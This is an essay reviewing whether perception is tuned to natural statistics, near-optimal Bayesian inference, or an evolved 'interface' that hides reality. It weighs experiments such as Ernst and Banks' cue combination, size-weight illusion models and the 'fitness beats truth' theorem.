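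When the payment depended on the angle, participants became better at judging the rare diagonal patches, whereas a code that only tracked the frequency of stimuli would be the same in both conditions. In a separate task, they reproduced diagonal angles more consistently and common angles less consistently. This happened only in the parts of the visual field where they had trained, which suggests a change at an early stage of vision. The samples were small (25 and 61 people) and several of the key effects barely passed the usual statistical threshold, so the finding needs repeating. If it is right, the code depends partly on natural statistics and partly on what an animal stands to gain or lose.

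The body's limits also matter. In their review *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, Koren and Panzeri (2026) argue that a realistic objective for sensory coding should include at least two terms besides accuracy, one of which is energy use. They simulated networks of spiking neurons that minimised either coding error alone or coding error plus the energy used by activity. Both kinds tracked a signal about equally well. But in the networks that minimised error alone, spike counts varied from trial to trial only about half as much as they do in real sensory cortex, while the networks that also minimised energy use came close to the real figure. Variability that looks like imprecise coding may therefore be part of an energy-efficient design.

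The other term is how easily later neurons can read a signal. Neurons often share noise, so that several fire too much or too little together, and in most recordings this reduces the information the group carries. A code designed only to carry information should avoid shared noise. Yet in recordings from mouse cortex that Koren and Panzeri discuss, these correlations were stronger when the mice made correct choices. Their explanation is that a neuron adds up its inputs over a very short time, so inputs that arrive together drive it more effectively. Ding and colleagues also found that shared noise reduces information in the salamander retina, but they regard the noise as a by-product of shared circuitry. The two explanations concern different tissues and could both be right. They also show how easily researchers can reinterpret an apparent flaw as a feature by adding a term to the objective,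 a habit Gould and Lewontin criticised.

A second blowfly neuron, H1, which responds to horizontal motion, shows how wide this freedom is. When Park and Pillow assumed the bell-shaped distribution of motion that the experimenters had used, the best exponent was 5.75. When they assumed that sudden fast motion was more common, as it is for a fly in free flight, the fit improved and the best exponent became 8.5. An exponent that high means that large errors are far worse than small ones, while the contrast cell's exponent of 1/2 means that they are only moderately worse. The two cells may serve such different purposes, but Park and Pillow do not claim so. They describe the H1 result as a fit to one recording that does not establish the neuron's objective.

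Even when researchers agree on the objective, a good match between two curves does not show how close a neuron is to the optimum, or how surprising that closeness is. In the example with eight contrasts, the evenly spaced levels achieved 85% of the maximum information without taking natural statistics into account. A real neuron that achieved 85% could therefore be called nearly optimal even if it had no tuning to natural statistics.

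In 2021 Młynarski and colleagues proposed a statistical way to deal with this. They start from a utility function U(θ), which gives the performance of a neuron with settings θ, and assign each possible neuron a prior probability proportional to exp(βU(θ)). When β is zero, all settings are equally likely. As β increases, the probability concentrates on the settings that perform best, until only the optimum is left. Researchers can estimate β from recordings and test whether it is greater than zero. This measures how strongly the data favour optimisation for a stated objective over no optimisation. It also accounts for how many different settings would do almost as well, so good performance is only weak evidence of optimisation if most neurons would reach it by chance.

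## Whether perception is near-optimal inference about the world

Even a very informative signal from the eye can't fully determine what is out there, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image. The brain therefore has to choose an interpretation. According to the Bayesian brain hypothesis, it does this by using the rules of probability to combine the evidence with a prior. *The Bayesian brain* (2004), a classic statement of the idea, includes the stronger claim that the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions, not just as single best guesses.

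The rule for combining the two is Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis about the world and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) is the posterior. The *likelihood*, P(E | H), is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

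Suppose a walker at dusk sees a curved object on a path where 1 in 20 objects is a snake and the rest are sticks. If 80% of the snakes look curved but only 10% of the sticks do, the probability of a snake is 0.8 × 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 30%. The evidence favours a snake by eight to one, but the object is probably a stick. The walker may sensibly jump back anyway, because stepping on a snake is much worse than avoiding a stick. A Bayesian account therefore needs a loss function as well as a prior and a likelihood to predict behaviour.

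Perceptual inference and faithful recording of the input are different goals. Shin (2026), in *The neural code of perceptual inference*, gives the example of a mouse looking for food, which doesn't need the fine details of something that is clearly neither food nor a threat. But if all interpretations are equally probable beforehand, the same code is best for both goals. Many laboratory experiments meet this condition, so Shin asks for more experiments with strong priors and ambiguous stimuli.

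### Combining sight and touch

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from people who looked at an object while holding it. Sight and touch each give a noisy estimate of its size. If the two sets of errors are independent and bell-shaped, and all sizes are equally probable beforehand, the most precise estimate is a weighted average. With σ for the standard deviation of each sense's errors, the weight on sight is

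w(sight) = (1/σ²(sight)) / (1/σ²(sight) + 1/σ²(touch)),

and touch gets the rest. The more reliable sense counts for more.

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested this by asking four people to judge the height of a simulated raised bar about 55 mm tall. The participants saw the bar as a pattern of dots in a mirror and felt it through two mechanical devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger as a real bar would. The experimenters could therefore make the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm, and make the image less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

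They first tested each sense alone. The threshold, which is proportional to σ, was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch, 4% for sight with a clear image, and 20% for sight with the noisiest image. These thresholds determine the predicted weights before the two senses are tested together. Sight should get a weight of 0.085²/(0.04² + 0.085²), or 0.82, when the image is clear, and only 0.15 when it is noisiest. A bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall should therefore seem about 56.9 mm tall with the clear image and 52.9 mm with the noisiest one.

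The judgements shifted from sight towards touch much as predicted. The level of noise changed randomly between trials and each bar was present for only a second, so people must have adjusted the weights very quickly. They received no feedback, and none of them noticed that the two heights sometimes conflicted.

The rule also predicts that two senses together will be more precise than either alone. The threshold falls most, by 29%, when the two are equally reliable. With a clear image it falls only from 4% to about 3.6%, which would be hard to detect in four people, so intermediate levels of noise are a better test. The measured thresholds were close to the predicted ones at those levels too.

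This is strong evidence because Ernst and Banks measured the noise first, which left them nothing to adjust to fit the results. But their calculation assumes a flat prior, so it shows that people handle unreliable evidence well, not that their expectations match nature. The brain also doesn't need to calculate variances to behave this way. Ernst and Banks suggest that each sense produces a hump of activity across neurons tuned to different heights, and that the brain multiplies the two humps together. A blurry image produces a broad hump, which has less influence on where the combined peak falls.

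### Expectations about edges

Natural scenes contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones. Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli (2011), in *Cardinal rules*, tested whether people expect this. A prior expectation should affect a judgement more when the evidence is poor, so they asked people to compare the orientations of noisier and less noisy patterns, and worked back from the discrepancies to the prior that would produce them. The priors they inferred for the four observers differed in detail, but all had peaks near horizontal and vertical. The average prior also resembled the distribution of edges in photographs, which was measured independently of the observers' behaviour.

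Harrison, Bays and Rideaux (2023), in *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system*, looked for the same prior in brain activity. They placed electrodes on the scalps of 36 people who watched striped patterns at random angles, each for a twentieth of a second. They trained a program to estimate the angle from the recordings, and its estimates were most precise for horizontal stripes. They then simulated the recordings that different populations of neurons would produce. Sharpening the tuning of neurons that prefer angles near horizontal and vertical did not reproduce the data. Adding more of these neurons came closer, and the best match favoured horizontal over vertical by about two to one.

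When Harrison and colleagues added up the tuning curves of this best population and took the exponential, the result matched the distribution of edges in natural scenes better than in scenes of buildings and streets. If real neurons are arranged like this, the brain needs no separate store of expectations about edges, because the number of neurons it devotes to each angle already encodes them. They take the poorer fit to built scenes as a sign that evolution may have influenced the tuning more than each person's own experience did.

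The evidence for this arrangement is indirect, since nobody recorded individual neurons. The sample was also unusual, because Harrison and colleagues excluded about half of the candidates, mostly for not showing a particular orientation bias in a separate task. However, recordings from an earlier experiment with different stimuli and a different task gave a very similar pattern.

### Biases away from the expected

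An edge tilted slightly away from horizontal often looks more tilted than it is. Such biases seem to contradict the Bayesian account, which predicts that the edge should look closer to horizontal if people expect horizontal edges. Researchers sometimes call these biases "anti-Bayesian", but Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker showed that an ideal observer would have them too if its senses used an efficient code.

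An efficient code for angles, like the blowfly's code for contrast, divides the possible inputs into ranges that occur equally often, so the ranges are narrow where inputs are common and wide where they are rare. Suppose an edge is tilted 10° from horizontal, and noise leaves an observer with three equally probable ranges: 8° to 9°, 9° to 11° and 11° to 15°. Their midpoints are 8.5°, 10° and 13°, which average 10.5°. An observer who wants to minimise squared error should report this average, and so will see the edge as more tilted than it is. The observer has still used the prior, because the prior is what made the three ranges equally probable.

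A different loss function reverses the bias. An observer who gains only by being exactly right should choose the angle with the most probability per degree. That angle lies in the narrowest range, between 8° and 9°, so the edge will seem too close to horizontal.

In Wei and Stocker (2017), in *Lawful relation between perceptual bias and discriminability*, this reasoning leads to a general formula. Let p(θ) be the prior for a stimulus θ, D(θ) the smallest difference that people can detect, and b(θ) the average bias. Efficient coding makes D(θ) proportional to 1/p(θ). When the noise is small and arises mainly inside the observer, b(θ) is proportional to the slope of 1/p(θ)². Putting the two together gives

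b(θ) ∝ (D(θ)²)′,

where the prime means the slope with respect to θ. The prior has dropped out, so experimenters can measure both sides of the formula without having to know what people expect.

For many quantities, the smallest detectable difference, D, grows in proportion to the quantity, θ, a regularity called Weber's law. If D = kθ, then D² = k²θ² and its slope is 2k²θ, so the bias should also grow in proportion to θ. Wei and Stocker found this in published measurements of how people see the fineness of stripes and the rate of flicker. The formula also gave the right pattern of bias for the orientation of edges, the direction of motion and the direction people feel they are heading.

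These comparisons mostly concern the shape of the curves, because the theory allows a different constant of proportionality for each quantity. For the speed of moving objects, the constant had to be negative. Wei and Stocker suggest that speed has an all-or-nothing loss function, since someone who wants to catch a moving object has to get its speed just right. That is possible, but they did not measure the loss separately, so the explanation does more to reconcile the theory with this result than to support it.

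The source of the noise also matters. When the stimulus itself is faint or degraded, people's estimates usually move towards the expected value, as *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes. The theory therefore permits biases in both directions. Experimenters can test its prediction because they can control how noisy a stimulus is. If researchers could instead pick the direction after seeing the results, permitting both would be a serious weakness.

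Some of these test results conflict with the simplest version of the theory. In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025), people judged proportions in displays of dots, and the proportions clustered around two values. People's estimates moved towards these values, as if they had learned what to expect without changing how they encoded it. If both the prior and the sensory code had adapted to the clusters, the estimates should have moved away from them. People may also introduce bias when they report what they perceived, so *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* adds a separate response stage to the model.

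*Bayesian efficient coding as a theory of perception* (Tomić, Lengyel and Bays, 2026), a recent review by supporters of the theory, is still optimistic. It credits the theory with explaining counterintuitive biases and linking them lawfully to thresholds and to the statistics of the environment. It also describes newer versions that divide a bias into one part due to encoding and another due to interpretation. These versions could explain the experiment with dots, because the two parts need not adapt at the same rate. But they lose some of the original theory's appeal, which was that a single prior determined both parts.

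### Why the smaller of two equal weights feels heavier

When people lift two objects of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier, even to people who know that the weights are the same. This *size-weight illusion* is hard to explain with a simple Bayesian account, because larger objects are usually heavier, so expectation should make the larger one feel heavier.

Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, applies Wei and Stocker's reasoning to the size-weight illusion. In a large sample of everyday objects that people can lift, weight and volume had a correlation of 0.67 on logarithmic scales. Someone who sees a large box therefore expects it to be heavy and, according to the theory, encodes heavy weights most finely. If the box is lighter than expected, the range of weights consistent with the sensation extends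 further on the light side, where the code is coarser. The average of that range is below the true weight, so the box feels lighter than it is. By the same reasoning, a small box of the same weight feels heavier than it is.

Bays fitted this model to data from 30 people who had lifted pairs chosen from twelve cubes. The model reproduced the overall illusion and its growth with the weight of the cubes. It also reproduced a less obvious pattern, in which the illusion was usually stronger for the smaller of two pairs with the same ratio of volumes.

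However, the model's prior came from the participants' judgements, not from the sample of everyday objects. The fit used five adjustable numbers for each person. For a given volume, the typical fitted prior had a standard deviation of 3.22 on the logarithmic scale, while Bays gives 0.361 for the real objects. The illusion goes in the direction expected of an efficient observer in a world where large things are heavy, but people don't seem to have a prior that matches that world.

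Other data are harder for the model to explain. In *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025) had 30 people lift every possible pair from a set of 15 cubes that differed in small steps of weight, size and density. Density affected perceived weight about three times as much when the cubes weighed nearly the same as when their weights were very different. Earlier experiments had mostly used equal weights, the case in which the effect is largest. Pisu and colleagues report that no existing model, including the one based on efficient coding, fits all the results. Their own formula accounts for 98% of the variation in average judgements, but it does not explain why people perceive weight that way.

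### Predictive coding and the free-energy principle

*Predictive coding* is one proposal for how neurons arrive at the answer that Bayes' rule specifies. Higher areas of the brain send predictions to lower areas, which return only the difference between the prediction and the input. If a higher area predicts a brightness of 10 and the input is 12, the lower area sends back an error of 2. Once the higher area corrects its prediction to 12, there is no error left to send.

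*With or without you* (Aitchison and Lengyel, 2017) explains why predictive coding and the Bayesian brain hypothesis are different ideas, though people often treat them as the same. A brain might transmit prediction errors only to avoid sending redundant signals, without using probabilities, and it might carry out Bayesian inference with neurons that never signal an error.

The *free-energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, is much broader. It holds that perception, learning and action all serve to minimise one quantity, *variational free energy*. If *s* is the sensory input, *h* its hidden causes and q(*h*) the brain's current beliefs about those causes, the free energy is

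F = −log p(*s*) + KL[q(*h*) ‖ p(*h* | *s*)].

The first term is large when the input is improbable under the brain's model of the world. The second measures how far the brain's beliefs are from the true posterior, and is zero when they agree. The brain can therefore lower F by improving its beliefs, which is perception, or by acting to receive more probable inputs. For example, a person who expects to be warm but feels cold can put on a coat.

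The main testable prediction of predictive coding is that neurons should respond less to what the brain expects. In *Expectation violations enhance neuronal encoding of sensory information*, mice saw striped patterns that rotated in a predictable sequence with an occasional surprise. Neurons in the primary visual cortex that were tuned to the expected angle responded much less than neurons tuned to other angles. Some of this could be adaptation, in which neurons respond less after recent activity whatever the animal expects. The best-fitting model needed both adaptation and expectation.

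*Prediction error and repetition suppression have distinct effects on neural representations* reports an experiment on 15 people that separated expectation from repetition more directly, by making repetitions likely in some blocks of trials and unlikely in others. Unexpected stimuli strengthened the signal about orientation in the electrical recordings, while repetition had no such effect soon after the stimulus appeared. Expectation clearly affects visual responses, but it is much less clear that prediction errors make up most of what neurons send to one another, as the full theory requires.

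The free-energy principle doesn't make comparable predictions on its own. It doesn't specify the brain's model of the world, so a theorist can describe almost any behaviour as minimising free energy by choosing a suitable model. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, complains that theorists have applied one of the principle's central concepts even to candle flames. Particular models based on the principle can be wrong, but a supporter can replace a failed model and keep the principle.

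### Where people fall short

In 2018 Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison surveyed research on perceptual decisions and found that people perform suboptimally in many kinds of task. They set poor thresholds for saying yes or no, trade speed against accuracy badly and misjudge how confident to be. Some experiments even found failures of cue combination. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) wrote that hundreds of papers had reported suboptimal inference.

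Yeon and Rahnev noticed that nearly all of this research gave people two options, whereas someone trying to identify a tree has many. In their first experiment, 32 people looked for half a second at 49 coloured circles. One of the four colours appeared 16 times and the others 11 times each, and people had to name the most common colour. They were right 69.2% of the time. In other blocks, they saw the same kind of display but then chose between two colours, one of which was correct.

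Suppose white was the most common colour but blue seemed to be, and a person must now choose between white and green. Someone who kept an impression of all four colours can still compare the two, but someone who kept only "blue" must guess. Yeon and Rahnev calculated that people would be right 84.2% of the time if they kept all four impressions and 79.7% if they kept only the strongest. People were actually right 78% of the time. In a second experiment, with six symbols and ten people, the predictions were 77.5% and 70.1%, and the actual figure was 71.6%.

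Yeon and Rahnev conclude that most sensory information never reaches the stage at which people decide. That may be right, but the loss of accuracy was moderate. In the first experiment, people scored 28 percentage points above guessing, out of a possible 34. The strongest impression is usually the most useful one, so a brain can discard a lot of information and still perform fairly well.

A more troubling failure is that people can misjudge how reliable their own judgement is. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) showed people eight striped patches and asked which way they tilted on average. They made the task harder either by lowering the contrast, so that each patch was difficult to see, or by making the tilts more varied, so that the patches were difficult to average. Each change reduced accuracy by about 12%.

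On some trials, a cue indicated the right answer with 75% reliability. People should rely more on such a cue when their own evidence is worse, and they did when the contrast was low. When the tilts were varied, they relied on it *less* than in the easy condition and were overconfident. In another experiment, instead of answering, participants could take a 75% chance of being marked correct. They did so less often with varied tilts than with low contrast, although they were no more accurate. People behaved this way even though they learned after each answer whether it was right.

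Herce Castañón and colleagues infer that people allow for noise in their senses but not for the noise they add when combining several pieces of information. This might explain why people look nearly optimal in studies of perception but much less so in studies of reasoning, which mostly involves combining conflicting evidence. People's confidence can also depend too much on prior expectations. According to *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence*, long-standing expectations affect how sure people feel more than they should, given how those people make decisions.

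### Choosing the prior afterwards

The critics' other main objection is that the theory can fit almost any result. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called many Bayesian models "just-so stories", much as Gould and Lewontin had described adaptationist explanations. They argued that modellers often adjust the priors and other assumptions after seeing the data. Mangalam makes the same complaint and adds that key terms keep changing meaning. "Precision", for example, can mean the strength of a neuron's response in one paper and attention in another.

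The best action depends on the prior multiplied by the loss, so behaviour alone can't separate the two. In the example of the walker, the odds of a snake after seeing the curved shape are 8 to 19. If missing a snake is ten times as bad as jumping away from a stick, the walker should jump, because 80 is more than 19. A second walker who thought both mistakes equally bad, but believed snakes were ten times as common relative to sticks, would jump in exactly the same situations. A researcher watching both walkers could not tell which one overestimated how common snakes are.

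Some of this evidence is much better than the rest because it is less open to the objection that the model was fitted afterwards. Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately and then predicted how they would combine, so the objection has little force against their result. Girshick and colleagues inferred a prior from behaviour but could check it against photographs. Bays had measurements of real objects, and the fitted prior did not agree with them. For the speed of moving objects, Wei and Stocker had to assume a special loss function, so the objection has a lot of force there.

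Defenders reply that Bayesian models have also predicted new results. The main example in *Bayesian causal inference* (Shams and Beierholm, 2021) is judging whether two signals have the same cause. If a flash and a sound come from nearly the same place, they are probably one event, and averaging their positions helps locate it. If they come from opposite sides of a room, averaging would give a position where nothing happened. A Bayesian observer estimates the probability of a common cause and combines the signals accordingly, so each signal should strongly shift the perceived position of the other when they are close together and hardly shift it when they are far apart. Shams and Beierholm report that experiments have confirmed novel predictions of this theory in a wide range of tasks, and in both humans and other primates.

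Another reply accepts that people fall short but holds that they still follow roughly the right procedure. Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, asked 30 people to find a tilted ellipse among others. Critics had pointed out that attributing errors to noisy vision can make poor decisions look optimal, so the study limited how freely its models could do this. On average, people's sensitivity was 18.1% below the optimum. A Bayesian model with some error in its calculations described their decisions much better than a flawless Bayesian model, and better than any of ten simpler rules. The added error gave this model two more adjustable parameters than the flawless one, but five of the simpler rules were also tested with added error and still described the decisions less well.

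### Optimal within limits

The most ambitious defence changes the definition of optimal. In *resource-rational* models, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out as a general approach in 2020, a good procedure is one that gives the best results after subtracting a penalty for the time and computation it uses.

For example, suppose that a brain can't calculate a whole posterior but can draw random samples from it and average them. If the posterior has a variance of 1, the expected squared error with *n* samples is 1 + 1/*n*. This is 2 with one sample, 1.5 with two and 1.33 with three, and it approaches an ideal observer's error of 1 as *n* grows. If each sample also carries a penalty equal to 0.1 units of error, the total is 1 + 1/*n* + 0.1*n*, which is lowest with three samples. A brain that takes three samples has a third more squared error than an ideal observer, but taking more or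 fewer would increase its total.

This is a reasonable way to think about a brain with limited energy and little time, and it may explain why people in Yeon and Rahnev's experiments kept only their strongest impression. But it gives the modeller another number to adjust. In the example, any cost above 0.5 makes a single sample the best choice, so a researcher who is free to set the cost can explain even very large errors as optimal. The approach explains behaviour only when researchers measure the cost independently, or change it (by imposing a deadline, for instance) and correctly predict how behaviour will change. Blindness to one's own noise is harder to explain this way, because the people in those experiments had feedback after every answer, and learning that varied displays were difficult does not seem to require much computation.

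The evidence for near-optimal inference is strongest for behaviour in fairly simple tasks. People give more weight to more reliable evidence, and their expectations about basic features such as edges resemble the statistics of natural scenes. This supports the idea that the brain is tuned to nature, but "near-optimal" is accurate only for some tasks. Good performance also doesn't show that the brain represents whole probability distributions. Multiplying two humps of neural activity can weight the senses correctly, and having more neurons for some features than others can act as a prior, without any part of the brain calculating with probabilities. Even an ideal observer may be systematically wrong about a particular edge or box, because the estimate with the lowest expected loss need not be the true one.

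## Whether selection for survival favours true perception

Natural selection acts on what animals do, so a perception can help an animal survive without being true. Male jewel beetles in Australia find mates by looking for something glossy, dimpled and brown. This worked well until people began to throw away beer bottles that looked like that, and the males swarmed over the bottles and ignored the females. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) argue in *The Interface Theory of Perception* that human perception is much more like the beetle's than people suppose.

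According to the *interface theory*, perception is like a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue, rectangular and in the top corner of the screen, but the file itself has none of these properties. The icon is still useful, because dragging it to the bin deletes the file. In the theory, physical objects are the icons, and space and time are the desktop. This is a much stronger claim than that people see some things wrongly. If it is right, a brain well suited to natural signals could still be a very poor guide to the structure of nature.

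The beetle example doesn't establish this by itself. Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, thinks the interface theory rests on misunderstandings about what perceptions represent. On Cohen's view, the beetle may correctly see a shiny brown surface and make its mistake afterwards, when it tries to mate with the object. The theory's main support comes from evolutionary simulations and a theorem.

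### When more is better only up to a point

In one simulation that Hoffman and colleagues describe, robots forage for cans on a grid where each square holds from 0 to 10. The payoff rises from 0 for an empty square to 10 for five cans, then falls back to 0 for ten cans. The robots see only two colours, and their genes determine which amounts look red and which look green. After 500 generations, all the skilled foragers saw 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans as one colour and every other amount as the other. They could therefore distinguish high payoffs from low ones, but a full square looked the same to them as an empty one.

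A simpler game shows why. Suppose an animal chooses between two patches, each equally likely to hold any whole amount from 0 to 10. It sees only their colours, but knows which colour is worth more on average. If it sees 2 to 8 as green and all other amounts as red, green patches are worth 6.57 on average and red ones 0.5. At least one patch is green in 105 of the 121 possible pairs, so the animal earns an average of 5.77 per choice. If an animal instead sees 0 to 5 as red and 6 to 10 as green, its colours track quantity, but red patches are worth 4.83 on average and green ones 3.8, so it earns only 4.62. Choosing at random earns 4.36. If offspring are proportional to earnings and the two types start out equally common, the first type will outnumber the quantity-tracking type by about 85 to 1 after twenty generations.

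Hoffman and colleagues report the same pattern in many such games. Accurate perception survives only if payoff rises or falls steadily with quantity. They expect this to be unusual, since either too little or too much water kills an animal.

However, the winning animal's colours still carry 0.95 bits about the number of cans, against 0.99 for the loser's, and when it sees green there are always between 2 and 8 cans. The animals differ in which amounts they can tell apart and, as in Park and Pillow's exam, the one with slightly less information does better. An animal that saw the exact number would earn 6.40, more than either. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) shows for a world of four states that adding distinctions never lowers the best possible payoff if the extra detail is free. The more accurate animal lost the can game because both animals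 had only two colours. Real perception also has limits and uses energy, so selection should favour useful distinctions over useless ones, but this is very different from hiding reality.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues offer a general proof. They imagine an organism with a fixed set of sensory states, each of which could have several causes. The organism knows the prior probability of each cause, how likely each cause is to produce each sensory state, and how much fitness each cause would bring. It must choose between things that produce different sensory states.

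Prakash and colleagues compare two ways of choosing. The "Truth" strategy finds the most probable cause of each sensory state and picks the state whose most probable cause is worth most. The "Fitness-only" strategy takes every possible cause *w* into account, and picks the sensory state *x* with the highest expected fitness,

F(*x*) = Σ f(*w*) P(*w* | *x*).

Their example has three foods and two sensations:

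| Food | Fitness | Probability given sensation 1 | Probability given sensation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| B | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| C | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

The Truth strategy treats the first sensation as food B and the second as food C, so it picks the first, which has an expected fitness of 5. But the second has an expected fitness of 6.6, because it offers a better chance of the very nutritious food A.

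The theorem concerns fitness functions and priors chosen at random. With *n* sensory states, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This bound is 50% for five states, 80% for eleven and 98% for 101.

The proof correctly shows that no strategy with the same information can beat Fitness-only, which has the highest expected fitness by definition. Its numerical bound is much less secure. To find how often both strategies choose the same thing, the proof divides *n* possible matches by *n*(*n* − 1)/2, the number of pairs of *different* things. For two sensory states this gives a probability of 2, which is impossible. The proof also assumes that all pairings are equally likely, but a sensation whose most probable cause is valuable will tend to have a high expected fitness too. If each sensation has only one possible cause, the two strategies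 always agree, however many sensations there are.

The definition of "Truth" is a bigger problem. A walker who jumps back from what is probably a stick, in case it is a snake, is following the Fitness-only strategy. The Truth strategy would walk on, because it acts only on the single best guess. Fitness-only uses P(*w* | *x*), the probabilities of what is actually on the path. The theorem therefore shows that acting on a single best guess is worse than considering all the possibilities, and an organism that follows Fitness-only may have an excellent model of the world.

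Prakash and colleagues say they described both strategies as inferring states of the world so that the comparison would be fair. They believe that real perception makes inferences only within its own space of representations, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Evolution could also have given an organism a table listing the value of each sensation (5 for the first and 6.6 for the second), without a model of foods. Such a table works only while the values stay the same. Prakash and colleagues extend the theorem to changing fitness functions, arguing that both strategies face the same function at any moment. That is true, but when an organism's needs change, it has to know something about the causes of its sensations to work out their new values.

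### One percept, many goals

In 2012, Hoffman and Singh considered whether an animal with many goals would evolve truer perception, and saw no principled reason why it should. The can game suggests one. Suppose that half the time the animal wants a middling amount, as before, and half the time it wants as little as possible, with a payoff of 10 minus the amount. It knows its current goal, but the colours stay the same. Its average earnings are then:

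| What it sees | Middling is best | Least is best | Both goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green for 2–8, otherwise red | 5.77 | 5.00 | 5.38 |
| Green for 3–7, otherwise red | **6.02** | 5.00 | 5.51 |
| Red for 0–5, green for 6–10 | 4.62 | **6.36** | 5.49 |
| Red for 0–2, green for 3–10 | 5.19 | 6.09 | **5.64** |

Green for 3 to 7 is the best colouring for the first goal but useless for the second, because red and green patches hold the same amount on average. The last colouring does best overall, though it is not the best for either goal alone, and it separates small amounts from large ones. The example somewhat favours accuracy, because the second payoff changes steadily with quantity.

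Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) excluded steady payoffs in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* and still found the effect. They simulated populations of 1,000 agents for 1,500 generations, again with eleven amounts and two colours, and ran each condition 1,000 times. They called a colouring veridical if all the red amounts were smaller than all the green ones, or the reverse. With one payoff function, the most common colouring at the end was veridical in 8% of runs. This rose to 12% with five functions and 97% with 2,000. Fewer functions were enough if they differed more from each other. With two functions that overlapped by about half, the most common colouring was veridical in 91% of runs, and with two that hardly overlapped, it was veridical in every run. Chance can't explain these results, because only about 1% of possible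 colourings are veridical.

Berke and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that perception stays the same when goals change. If an apple looked one way to a hungry person and another way to a person who wanted something to throw, each goal could have its own misleading interface. Berke and colleagues note that visual illusions persist even when people know about them, which suggests that the rest of the mind can't easily change what people see. They acknowledge that psychologists still dispute this, and state their conclusion conditionally. Participants in Schaffner and colleagues' experiment did learn to see profitable angles more precisely, but they needed training to do so, and their perception probably didn't change from one moment to the next.

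Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reaches a similar result for an animal that combines two senses. Some bark beetles choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark. In Martínez's model, the best concentration of a chemical is 0.2 if the bark is dark and 0.8 if it is light, and payoff falls on either side of the best value. The nose can send only four signals and has no information about the bark. If the signals follow the order of the concentrations, a later stage can select the low ones for dark bark and the high ones for light bark. This gives an average payoff of 0.66, compared with 0.44 for the best signals based directly on payoff. With only one kind of bark, payoff signals do better, at 0.67 compared with 0.48 for ordered signals. Ordered signals do better when the two best concentrations are more than about 0.15 apart, so the animal's situation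 doesn't have to be very complicated for them to have the advantage.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, turns the argument into a theorem that covers both sides of the debate. If f(*w*) is the payoff of state *w* for a given goal, the quantity that matters for any two states is

σ²(*w*₁, *w*₂) = E[(f(*w*₁) − f(*w*₂))²],

where E is the average over all the animal's goals. If σ² is zero, the animal can confuse the two states without any loss. If it is positive, confusing them makes its estimates of payoff worse. In the can game, 0 and 10 cans both pay nothing when a middling amount is best, so σ² is zero. With the second goal included, the payoffs are 10 and 0 half the time, so σ² is 50. Selection should preserve the distinctions that the animal's goals require, as far as its perceptual capacity allows, and new goals can add to these distinctions but never remove any. Dalla Riva's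 measure of success is how accurately an animal estimates payoffs, so it can count a distinction as necessary even if it never changes a choice.

An animal may have to know more than how good or bad things are, even to meet a single need. Dalla Riva cites the psychologist Barton Anderson's point that an animal regulating its body has to know which way to correct an error. If too much salt and too little salt produce the same "bad" feeling, the animal cannot tell whether to look for salt or avoid it.

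### Whether the theory undermines its own evidence

Interface theory relies on evolution, but scientists learned about evolution from fossils, animals and DNA. The theory implies that these are only icons, so it is hard to see how they can be evidence for it. Prakash and colleagues rely instead on *universal Darwinism*, the idea that selection is an abstract process that occurs wherever things vary and copy themselves with unequal success. The theorem then doesn't need physical organisms. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) objects that this makes the result circular, because such a process favours whatever improves fitness, and the theorem doesn't help identify what that is.

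A proof about an abstract process can be valid whether or not people perceive the world accurately. But applying it to humans requires knowing that they evolved in this way and what their fitness functions were like. Hoffman and colleagues argue that payoffs usually rise and then fall by pointing to thirst, drowning and salt, which are facts about bodies and water. If bodies and water are only icons, these facts don't show what the real fitness functions are like.

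A defender could say that the argument assumes the ordinary view only to refute it. The journal version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) can be read this way, since it begins by supposing that perception infers states of the objective world. But this strategy requires deriving a contradiction from the ordinary view, and none follows if the fittest organism can have accurate beliefs about the causes of its sensations. A modest version of the theory, on which perception distorts some things and omits others, avoids the problem and is consistent with biologists being able to tell a bottle from a beetle, which the jewel beetle example requires.

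### Must a good regulator contain a model?

An older theorem seems to support the opposite conclusion. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that their structures match exactly. They inferred that a brain must model its environment insofar as it succeeds efficiently in keeping an animal alive. People often shorten this result to the paper's title.

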